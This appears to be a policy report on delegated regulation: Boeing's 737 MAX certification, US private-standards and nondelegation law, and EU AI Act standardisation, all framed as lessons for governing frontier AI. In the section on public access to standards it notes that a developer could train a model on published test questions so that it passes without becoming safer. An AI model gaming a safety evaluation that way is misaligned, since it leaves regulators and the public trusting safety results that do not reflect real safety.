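Boeing's safety assessment treated one MCAS failure condition as hazardous, so the limit was about one in 10 million per flight hour. To reach that figure, Boeing's engineers took credit for the fact that the aircraft would seldom be in the part of its flight range where the failure mattered. They put that probability at one in 1,000:

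10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

On this reasoning, the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The reviewers objected that the factor of one in 1,000 came from FAA guidance on handling qualities. They understood that it was meant there for choosing which cases to test in flight. The industry did not normally use it in this kind of safety calculation.

The assessment also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would travel 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought the pilots could easily overcome.

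On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, and the crew lost control soon after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died. The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board.

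### What Boeing told the FAA

At the start of the project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how an applicant will show compliance. As work progressed, it delegated more plans, including some it had originally kept, as well as safety documents on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the FAA does not seem to delegate the acceptance of plans widely. A delegate who accepts a plan helps decide what evidence will be enough, which takes more judgement than checking evidence against a plan the FAA has already approved.

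The FAA made these choices with poor information. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. It spread the description of the system over several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737. FAA engineers received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files. The reviewers accepted that Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but concluded that an engineer who relied on the submitted documents would not have learned which signals the system used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

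At least some of this was intentional. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites an internal Boeing email from June 2013 about a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function called speed trim. The plan was meant to avoid tougher certification requirements and extra pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with it.

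In 2016, a Boeing employee with the same kind of authority raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The employee did not pass these concerns on to the FAA. Boeing also had a simulator result in which one of its test pilots needed more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, contradicting the company's four-second assumption. The pilot judged the outcome "catastrophic". The House staff acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to share this result, and argued that the law should create one.

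The FAA board that assessed pilot training also knew too little about MCAS to judge what pilots needed to learn about it. During certification, information about MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual.

The Department of Transportation's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reached a similar view in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

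### Which mistakes would FAA engineers have made too?

Even if FAA engineers had made every finding on the 737 MAX themselves, they would still have used the agency's guidance on pilot response, which often assumes that a pilot needs one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. The guidance set how long test pilots should wait before correcting a failure they knew was coming, but manufacturers had come to use it as a design assumption about airline pilots on ordinary flights.

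The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported these times. The three-second assumption went back to the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Yet an applicant had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. An FAA engineer who followed the guidance would probably have accepted Boeing's four seconds.

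The requirements also had weaknesses that more federal inspectors would not have removed. Boeing and the FAA followed the rule for changed products, but it did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted across the whole aircraft. An FAA circular contradicted the regulation on flight manuals, which let Boeing put most operating procedures in a manual that the agency did not approve.

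Delegation did harm by removing independent review of the design. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to design changes that improved safety. Nobody can prove this, but it is plausible, because an engineer who saw the whole design could have questioned it without new research. A single sensor could trigger the system, and the pilots were the main protection against a false reading. Under Boeing's own instructions for safe design, engineers were supposed to remove a hazard or add protective features before relying on the crew.

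One test shows how the two kinds of mistake could combine. Boeing had to demonstrate that pilots could control the aircraft after the stabiliser had moved to the wrong position. The regulation specified three seconds of movement, and the test used the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, so the stabiliser moved 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate it would have moved 0.81 degrees, about a third more. Choosing the slower rate was a judgement about how to show compliance, and an independent engineer might have challenged it.

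Some failures could have happened with or without delegation. A manufacturer can withhold a simulator result from a federal engineer as well as from its own delegates. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists and sided with Boeing. FAA staff had already made the finding in those cases, so ending delegation would not have helped.

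### Pressure on the people making findings

FAA procedures require a company to let the members of its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit work without undue pressure from the rest of the business. Competition with the Airbus A320neo gave Boeing strong reason to hurry, and the House staff found that the company made extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the MAX on schedule.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of undue pressure on the unit's engineers. The FAA had interviewed members of the unit, recorded a finding about pressure and required corrective action. Boeing's procedures also made it harder for the engineers to get help, because they first had to try to resolve any problem inside the unit. They could contact the FAA directly only with technical questions about one of the agency's documented methods, and then had to give the unit a summary of the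 conversation. According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about potential undue pressure on unit members, in June 2019 and March 2020.

MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff and produced a draft report in February 2020. Of those who responded, 49% believed that safety concerns and incidents would not be addressed, 43% thought the FAA delegated too many certification activities to industry, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report safety problems. The survey covered the whole safety organisation, not just the office that dealt with Boeing, so it provides little evidence about the MAX in particular. But an employee who expects managers to ignore a concern has less reason to challenge a manufacturer's delegate.

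Boeing controlled the pay and careers of the employees who certified compliance on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA was supposed to direct their judgement. Evaluators whom an AI developer hires to test its models could face a similar conflict.

### The 2020 reform act

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restricted it for any "critical system design feature", meaning one whose failure, alone or combined with other failures, could have hazardous or catastrophic results. Under a new paragraph in United States Code Section 44702(d), the FAA may not delegate findings of compliance on such a feature, or the review of its safety assessment, until the agency has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the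 FAA and gives the agency a role in approving the members of an ODA unit.

Under the new paragraph, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption for the MAX before delegating the findings that depended on it, because Boeing itself had classified an MCAS failure as hazardous. The Act also addresses the standards and delegation problems together, because federal staff must now question an assumption they might previously have copied from their own guidance.

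The new restriction has two weak points. The FAA can exempt a matter by deciding that it is a "routine task", and MCAS might have looked routine to somebody who knew it only as an extension of speed trim. The restriction also depends on somebody recognising early enough how serious a failure could be. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended that the FAA re-examine hazards classed as "major", the next class down, wherever pilot action is a key protection, in case they could be catastrophic. A feature wrongly placed in that class could escape the restriction.

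The Act also could not immediately give the FAA more engineers. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (February 2021) reported that the DOT Office of Inspector General had found the agency still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's delegates and was struggling with limited engineering resources. The FAA agreed with all 14 of the office's recommendations, but the Inspector General was not convinced that the agency's oversight could identify the next serious risk in Boeing's unit.

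### The door plug and the return of Boeing's powers

The MAX crashes raised the question of whether Boeing's staff should make findings about a design. The FAA also had to decide whether Boeing's staff should issue each new aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019, and for the 787 in February 2022 after production defects that included gaps in the fuselage. Boeing kept its ODA and continued other delegated work. View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried to restore Boeing's authority to issue the certificates in August 2023. The Inspector General later found that the officials had not used objective criteria, that problems in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the 787 decision was based on only three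 inspections.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. The accident halted the return of Boeing's certification powers, although FAA inspectors, not Boeing's delegates, had signed the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since 2019, including this one. Having the FAA sign instead of Boeing had not exposed a mistake made earlier in production and hidden behind a cabin wall.

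The FAA returned this power to Boeing in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. It let Boeing resume certifying all new aircraft of both types from 20 July.

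Alternating weeks between Boeing's staff and the FAA gave a better basis for the decision than three inspections. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, they should have recorded fewer problems in their weeks than the FAA did in its own. However, the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and Boeing's staff knew that the agency was comparing their results with its own. The comparison also could not reveal defects that both groups overlooked, such as missing bolts behind a panel. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time looking for risks earlier in manufacturing, when a missing bolt could still be visible.

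The decision did not let Boeing approve new designs on its own. According to View from the Wing, it does not cover the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10, two further versions of the aircraft. The FAA renewed Boeing's whole ODA for three years in May 2025, so it must decide on the arrangement again by May 2028.

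## Can a US regulator leave technical specifications to a standards body?

Congress let the FAA delegate findings of compliance to Boeing's staff, but not the writing of airworthiness rules. Private committees still write many of the standards aircraft makers follow, and how far a regulator can legally rely on them depends on how binding it makes them. A regulator may accept a private standard as one way to comply, or make a particular edition compulsory. The law is unsettled on whether later editions can bind firms automatically, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private body may enforce the rules it writes.

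| Force of the private body's work | Example | Who can impose a new duty | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted way to comply | ASTM standards for small aeroplanes | The regulator | Settled: allowed |
| Compulsory in a dated edition | ASTM's 1993 helmet standard, as interim law | Congress or an agency | Settled: allowed |
| Compulsory once an agency approves the draft | Electric grid reliability standards | The agency | Allowed, with some doubt about how far the agency must be able to edit |
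| Compulsory in each new edition, automatically | Actuarial standards for Medicaid payments | The private body | Contested |
| Private body investigates and punishes | Horseracing | The private body, subject to later review | Contested: appeals courts disagree |

### Standards that a firm can decline

Applicants can decline to use ASTM's standards for small aeroplanes, so nobody has to do anything new when ASTM revises them. A small firm may have little choice but to use them, because developing its own method and defending it to the FAA costs money. But this pressure is commercial, and the firm can still take its case to a public official.

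Congress favours private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 tells federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless this would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that writes its own standard must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president.

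Under OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, a voluntary consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process and offer appeals. It must also work by consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The circular leaves agencies to determine the acceptable risk and the level of protection, and encourages them to use private standards for the tests that show whether a product meets the limit. For AI, a regulator would decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and a committee would specify how to measure that help. These two decisions are hard to separate completely, as with the test line on a bicycle helmet.

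The preference in the 1995 Act covers only standards from consensus bodies, which must have a balance of interests. A group made up of the few companies that train frontier models would struggle to show that balance. An agency could still use the group's standards, because the circular does not forbid it, but the Act would not require the agency to do so.

### A dated edition with the force of law

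A standard has more force when a regulation incorporates it by reference. Federal law then treats the cited text as if the agency had published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, if the journal's director approves and the text is "reasonably available" to the people it affects. The director's rules limit each approval to one edition. If the standards body later revises its text, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends its regulation, normally after asking for public comment.

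Adopting a specific edition of a private standard is constitutionally secure because the agency has seen and chosen the exact words. However, the law can fall far behind the standards body's current edition. In 2022 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration was still citing a 1969 edition of the private standard for forklift trucks, which the standards body had replaced many times. Forklifts change slowly enough that an old edition is still somewhat useful, but a test of AI models written even two years ago may no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

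### Who can read a standard that has become law?

Because standards bodies sell their documents, the public may have to pay to read part of the law. Federal rules require an agency to explain how affected people can obtain an incorporated standard, but do not require free copies. Many standards bodies do offer read-only versions online.

Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal materials, posted incorporated standards online for anyone to download. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* that posting these standards without seeking a profit was fair use, a defence in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The nonprofit was telling people what the law required, and it had to copy the whole text to do so. The publishers had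 not shown serious harm to their sales, even though the standards had been online for years. By then they had also issued newer editions, while regulators still cited the old ones.

The standards are still under copyright. The ruling does not settle whether a company may sell copies, and it does not cover standards that no government has incorporated into law. A firm may therefore still have to buy a standard that a regulator only accepts as one method of compliance. The case also leaves open how standards bodies would pay for their work if free copies began to reduce sales.

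Publishing an AI test suite carries a different risk, because a developer could train its model on the questions and the model could pass without becoming safer. A helmet maker who studies the 300 g test must still build a helmet that absorbs the blow. Some questions about biological weapons would also be unsafe to publish. A regulator might publish the required result and scoring method and keep the questions secret, but developers could then argue that the binding text was not reasonably available to them.

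### Why a private body cannot have the last word

The private nondelegation doctrine starts from the separation of powers. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, reasoned that if the branches cannot trade these powers among themselves, they also cannot hand them unchecked to private people, who are not elected and cannot be impeached.

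Private lawmakers may also compete with the firms they regulate. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that would have bound smaller coal producers to minimum wages and maximum hours that the largest producers negotiated with mine workers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and held that it violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

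Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court allowed regional boards of coal producers to propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the boards were lawful because they worked under the commission's authority and surveillance.

The Supreme Court applied this principle again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs, which helps determine how much each telecoms company must pay. The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped these estimates. The Court replied that they "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". The FCC also appoints the nonprofit's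 board, approves its budget, can revise its projections and sets the final rate.

The ruling makes it easier for an agency to rely on outside experts, because a court will not necessarily examine how much thought officials gave a recommendation before approving it. But officials must have the power to decide and must actually approve the recommendation.

Scholars disagree about where the doctrine comes from and whether it exists as a separate rule. The abstract of Mishra's *An Executive-Power Non-Delegation Doctrine for the Private Administration of Federal Law* (2015) traces the Supreme Court's early limits to Congress's legislative power and to due process, and suggests a further limit based on the president's executive power. Volokh (2024) argues that none of the relevant constitutional doctrines categorically rules out private delegation. He thinks courts should consider how tightly the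 law constrains the delegate and whether the delegate is biased, factors that could also invalidate a delegation to a public body. If courts adopted his view, an AI standards body might need less agency approval, but it would still have to answer the objection that its members were regulating their rivals.

### Can future editions bind automatically?

An agency cannot avoid the approval requirement by incorporating "the latest edition" of a standard, because the Federal Register's rules limit approval to a fixed text. Congress could write "the latest edition" into a statute, and a regulation can sometimes refer to a profession's standards without naming an edition. Either approach unavoidably raises the constitutional question of whether a private body can be given the power to change legal requirements.

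The closest test was *Texas v. Rettig*, a 2021 case about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Federal rules required actuaries to certify the rates that states paid insurers, using standards set by the private Actuarial Standards Board. In 2015 the board issued a standard that counted certain taxes and fees among the costs those rates had to cover. Several states objected that a private board had increased their bills.

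The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the arrangement because the federal health department had accepted the board's standards and made the final decision on each contract. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022, but Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, wrote that the delegation raised an important constitutional question.

US accounting works similarly. In 2002, Congress authorised the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to recognise a private body's accounting principles, and the SEC recognises those of the Financial Accounting Standards Board. The SEC does not vote separately on each new standard before listed companies must follow it, though it can impose a different rule.

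These examples show that US regulation already tolerates some automatic updating, but they don't establish that an AI regulator could safely rely on it. The actuarial standards were used in a decision that a federal department still had to make, and the SEC can override the accounting board. The Supreme Court has not approved a scheme in which a private committee's revision immediately makes a previously lawful product unlawful. After *Consumers' Research*, the lack of any official approval would be an obvious ground for a legal challenge.

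### How the grid regulator approves standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private nonprofit, drafts compulsory standards for the electric grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it in the United States. Congress created this arrangement in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

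NERC traditionally assigns a standard to a drafting team, takes comments, and puts the draft to a vote of groups that include utilities, generators and large customers. After NERC's board adopts the draft, FERC decides whether it is reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but may not defer to NERC on how the standard would affect competition. A technical rule can still favour one group of companies over another, so this exception addresses the concern in *Carter Coal*.

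The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) may approve a reliability standard proposed by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) or send it back. It may also order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but cannot write one itself. In its first large review, in 2007, FERC approved 83 of 107 standards and ordered NERC to change 56 of them. A regulator that cannot write standards can therefore still influence their content considerably.

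A case from the following decade shows how long the process takes under pressure. In April 2013 gunmen fired on the Metcalf electrical substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC delivered one in 11 weeks. FERC approved it six months later, but ordered NERC to remove the word "widespread" from a description of the grid instability that utilities had to guard against, because the word might exclude important sites. The standard took effect in October 2015, about 19 months after FERC's first order.

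FERC's approval gives these standards the official decision that *Consumers' Research* requires. It is slightly less certain that FERC has enough power to change them, because the commission in *Adkins* could modify proposals, whereas FERC can only return them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026), a proposal for an AI regulator, notes that some courts have suggested an agency must be able to edit a private body's rules. It would let the supervisor write its own rule if the private body missed a deadline or responded inadequately.

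The 2005 law lets FERC act against NERC to ensure that it complies with FERC's orders, so Thomas's further claim that FERC cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response is too strong. But if NERC keeps returning weak drafts, FERC cannot substitute a standard of its own. An AI regulator facing an urgent danger would need that power more than FERC does.

### When the private body also enforces the rules

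Courts disagree most clearly over horseracing. In 2020 Congress put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervising it. Five of the Authority's nine directors come from outside the industry.

Under the original law, the FTC had to approve any of the Authority's rules that were consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit struck down the law in November 2022. Within weeks, Congress amended it to let the FTC cancel, add to or modify the Authority's rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits accept that this solved the problem with rulemaking.

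They still disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, demand records, search stables, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. Its penalties normally take effect at once, although an administrative law judge and then the FTC can review them. The Authority fined one veterinarian $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months after investigators found that he had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The FTC declined to review the case. By June 2026 the Authority had published more than 3,300 enforcement rulings.

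Judge Duncan (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that review at the end of the process came too late. He compared the Authority to private car enthusiasts who stop speeding drivers and write tickets that the police may later cancel. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. A driver who settled by paying a reduced fine might never reach a public official.

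The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025, finding that the FTC has the final say over enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judges also noted that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before taking enforcement action. The Authority had never used its power to sue in federal court. The challengers were attacking the law as a whole, so they had to show that no application of it could be valid.

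Each court has a good point. The FTC's power to review fines does not let it control an investigation that ends in a settlement. But the FTC could control investigations by making a rule, and it seems odd to strike down the whole enforcement scheme because the agency has chosen not to. *Consumers' Research* supports the Sixth Circuit by focusing on an agency's authority rather than how readily it gives approval. However, the nonprofit in that case estimated costs and did not search anyone's property.

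*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) was a narrower ruling. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its member securities brokers under government supervision. It tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure. The federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the merits, because expulsion could have destroyed Alpine's business before any government official looked at the case. The court let FINRA's hearing continue.

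The grid arrangement avoids part of this problem. A NERC penalty takes effect no sooner than 31 days after NERC notifies FERC. FERC can review the penalty or bring its own enforcement case. But NERC and its regional partners can still open investigations without FERC's permission, so the Fifth Circuit's reasoning might threaten some of their work.

The Supreme Court may settle the question soon. Its docket for the Sixth Circuit case, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026), records a request for review in May. The federal government has also asked the justices to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The requests were pending on 8 September 2026. A third appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld the law in 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider. TDN's *Anti-HISA Lawsuit by Three States Asks for Yet Another Go* (2026) reported that the Eighth Circuit had not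 yet heard arguments 11 months after that order.

Congress could avoid the private nondelegation doctrine by making the body part of the government, but the body's leaders might then count as federal officers. The Constitution requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint such officers. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that this requirement should also apply to the directors of the horseracing Authority, a private body, because they hold significant federal power. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument. If the Supreme Court accepted the argument, leaders chosen by an industry body could not make binding rules.

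### An AI test suite that changes overnight

Suppose Congress forbids developers from releasing a frontier model unless it passes the current test suite of a private AI standards body. On Monday, without approval from any federal official, the body adds a test for a newly discovered method of cyberattack. The test takes effect at midnight, and on Tuesday a developer has to cancel the release of a model that had passed every test on Sunday.

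This scheme would probably fail under *Consumers' Research*, because no agency approved the new duty before it took effect. Giving an agency power to cancel the test later would help, but the developer would already have lost the right to release its model. If rival developers sat on the committee, the developer could also invoke *Carter Coal*, because the rivals might have chosen a test that their own models already passed. A board with a majority of outsiders would weaken this complaint, but the duty would still lack an agency's approval.

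*Rettig* suggests that Congress might defensibly let the private body update its tests automatically if an agency decided on each release and could disregard a bad test. The agency would use the test results to inform its decision. This arrangement would be easier to defend if the agency actually examined the evidence than if it blocked every model that failed.

Congress could also put the required level of safety in a regulation and treat the test suite as one accepted way to meet it. The body could then add an alternative test immediately without imposing a new duty. But many urgent revisions would make the tests stricter. Withdrawing an old test that developers had relied on would have much the same effect as imposing a new one, so the agency should have to approve the withdrawal.

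Under the strongest legal design, a revision would become compulsory only if an agency adopted it, and the agency could change or reject it. Congress could let the agency approve a revision the same day in an emergency, with public comment afterward and a firm expiry date. The agency could also have a separate power to pause a release while it examined a new danger, so that an official, rather than the standards body that provides the test, would impose the delay.

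### Does public supervision remove the advantage of speed?

Supporters of private rulemaking often say that it moves faster than government. In an undated commentary, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government supervision needed to make private rulemaking constitutional threatens this advantage. Supervision close enough to keep public power out of private hands brings back the approvals and appeals that the private body was supposed to avoid.

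The history of securities regulation supports this concern. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas expected stock exchanges to take the lead, with the government ready to intervene. In 1975, after gaps appeared in the exchanges' performance, Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change private rules. Congress could likewise give a regulator more power over an AI body's rules, especially after a serious accident.

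Cato proposes separating testing and auditing from enforcement. Private bodies could develop tests and carry out audits with little supervision, because these activities do not by themselves force anyone to act. An agency would control fines, compelled disclosure and decisions to block a model. Congress could set deadlines for the agency's review and decide whether a developer may release its model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. Officials would not have to review every change to a test, but a developer facing a blocked release would still have to wait for their decision.

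Thomas argues that a private body has other advantages even when an agency must approve its rules. He estimates that a top AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which Congress does not let agencies pay. He also expects the private body to draft rules faster and with better knowledge of the technology. He accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same freedom to hire and spend. The private body's advantage therefore depends partly on what Congress is willing to do.

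The grid standard gives some support to both sides. NERC wrote its draft in 11 weeks, but utilities did not have to comply until well over a year later. Some of that delay led to better protection, because FERC's review corrected a word that could have weakened the standard. The FAA was also slow to review ASTM's small-aeroplane standards, but much of that delay came from the agency's own workload. The Constitution did not require it, and a deadline would not have prevented it unless the FAA had enough engineers to do the work.

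The horseracing law gives the FTC 60 days to decide on a proposed rule, and Congress could choose a shorter period for AI tests. After *Consumers' Research*, a quick approval is probably lawful even if the agency approves nearly every proposal. But a regulator that approves every revision without understanding it would not catch a test that was too weak or designed to hurt a competitor. The agency would need its own AI specialists to review a new test in days, even if a private body drafted it.

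## How has Europe's reliance on standards bodies worked for AI?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and leaves most of the technical detail to private standards bodies. Their standards gain legal effect only when the European Commission accepts them. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and accepted the first in October 2026. By then, the EU had postponed the requirements that the standards support. The EU chose a different arrangement for general-purpose models, which include frontier models.

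### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product law has set "essential requirements" in legislation and left the detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from recognised European standards bodies.

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, as a program that ranks job applicants could. Articles 9 to 15 require the program's provider to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, explain the system to employers, allow human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not specify how accurate the rankings must be.

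The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations, to fill in such details. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts write the drafts, and the national organisations collect public comments and vote. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex linking each legal requirement to the relevant clauses.

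Under Article 40, a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the system does not comply. A provider may use another method, as an aircraft maker may depart from an FAA circular, but must then justify it.

Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A provider that does not follow them must justify its solution as at least equivalent. The US grid regulator has no comparable power to adopt its own standards.

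### When an outside body has to check

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products under EU law. Article 43 of the AI Act does not require one for every high-risk system. The maker of the job-ranking program assesses its own product and declares that it complies. The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may do this only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it generally needs a notified body. When AI is a safety component of a medical device, the assessment follows medical-device law, which often requires a notified body.

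A high-risk product stays in that category even if its maker applies the standards. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission confirmed this in May 2026, after some in industry had hoped that standards plus self-assessment would be enough to take a product out of the category.

Without a standard, therefore, the job-ranking company would have to guess what regulators will accept, while the face-recognition company would have to hire a notified body. Similarly, nearly all manufacturers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive notified-body assessments of its cybersecurity until the EU harmonised the standards in 2025, according to Smith, a consultant on AI standards.

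### Missed deadlines and a new law

The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, gives the committee's own timeline. The first request, M/593, set a deadline of April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission adopted a revised request, M/613, with a deadline of August 2026. Smith gives the original target as August 2025, but the committee missed that date too.

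The revised deadline for the standards fell in the same month that the duties for job-ranking programs and similar systems began, which left the Commission no time to review them. The first standard took three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. Even if JTC 21 had delivered everything on time, providers would probably have had to comply before they could rely on the standards.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two bodies' technical boards decided in October 2025 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee's working groups would receive the drafts for information and final comments before public enquiry, when national members and outsiders respond. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual formal vote and leave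 any comments for the next edition. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes heated disputes among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Critics had good reasons to object to the October measures, which excluded most committee members from writing the six drafts and meant that a serious flaw found during the enquiry could become part of a standard with legal effect before anyone fixed it. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the groups representing consumers and workers, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. This reply is fair about who can comment, but it does not answer the concern about postponing corrections.

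The EU then postponed the deadline for companies. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, duties for uses such as employment, education and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late. Civil aviation mostly follows its own legislation.

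In the recitals to the new law, the European Union (2026) blamed the late standards and member states' delays in setting up supervision and conformity assessment. These delays could have left a company with no standard to follow and no notified body to hire.

Although the standards were voluntary, legislators changed the start date of a legal duty largely because a private committee had not finished writing them. The Commission's power to reject a bad standard did not let it speed up the committee's work.

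The European Commission also did not use its fallback, which was to write common specifications itself. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning common specifications but might issue guidance. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the guidance would be non-binding. The Commission said it valued the consensus behind standards. It would also have had to solve the technical problems that were holding up JTC 21. The power to write rules is of limited use without enough staff to write them, and about a dozen officials had reviewed the drafts the year before.

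### The first standard and the missing ones

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says that providers who implement it are presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

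The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including this one, risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Early in 2026, CADE reported that several standards would arrive only by April 2027. In January 2026, ETSI, another European standards body, published EN 304 223, a cybersecurity standard for AI. It offers firms a baseline, but a standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless the Commission cites it for that purpose.

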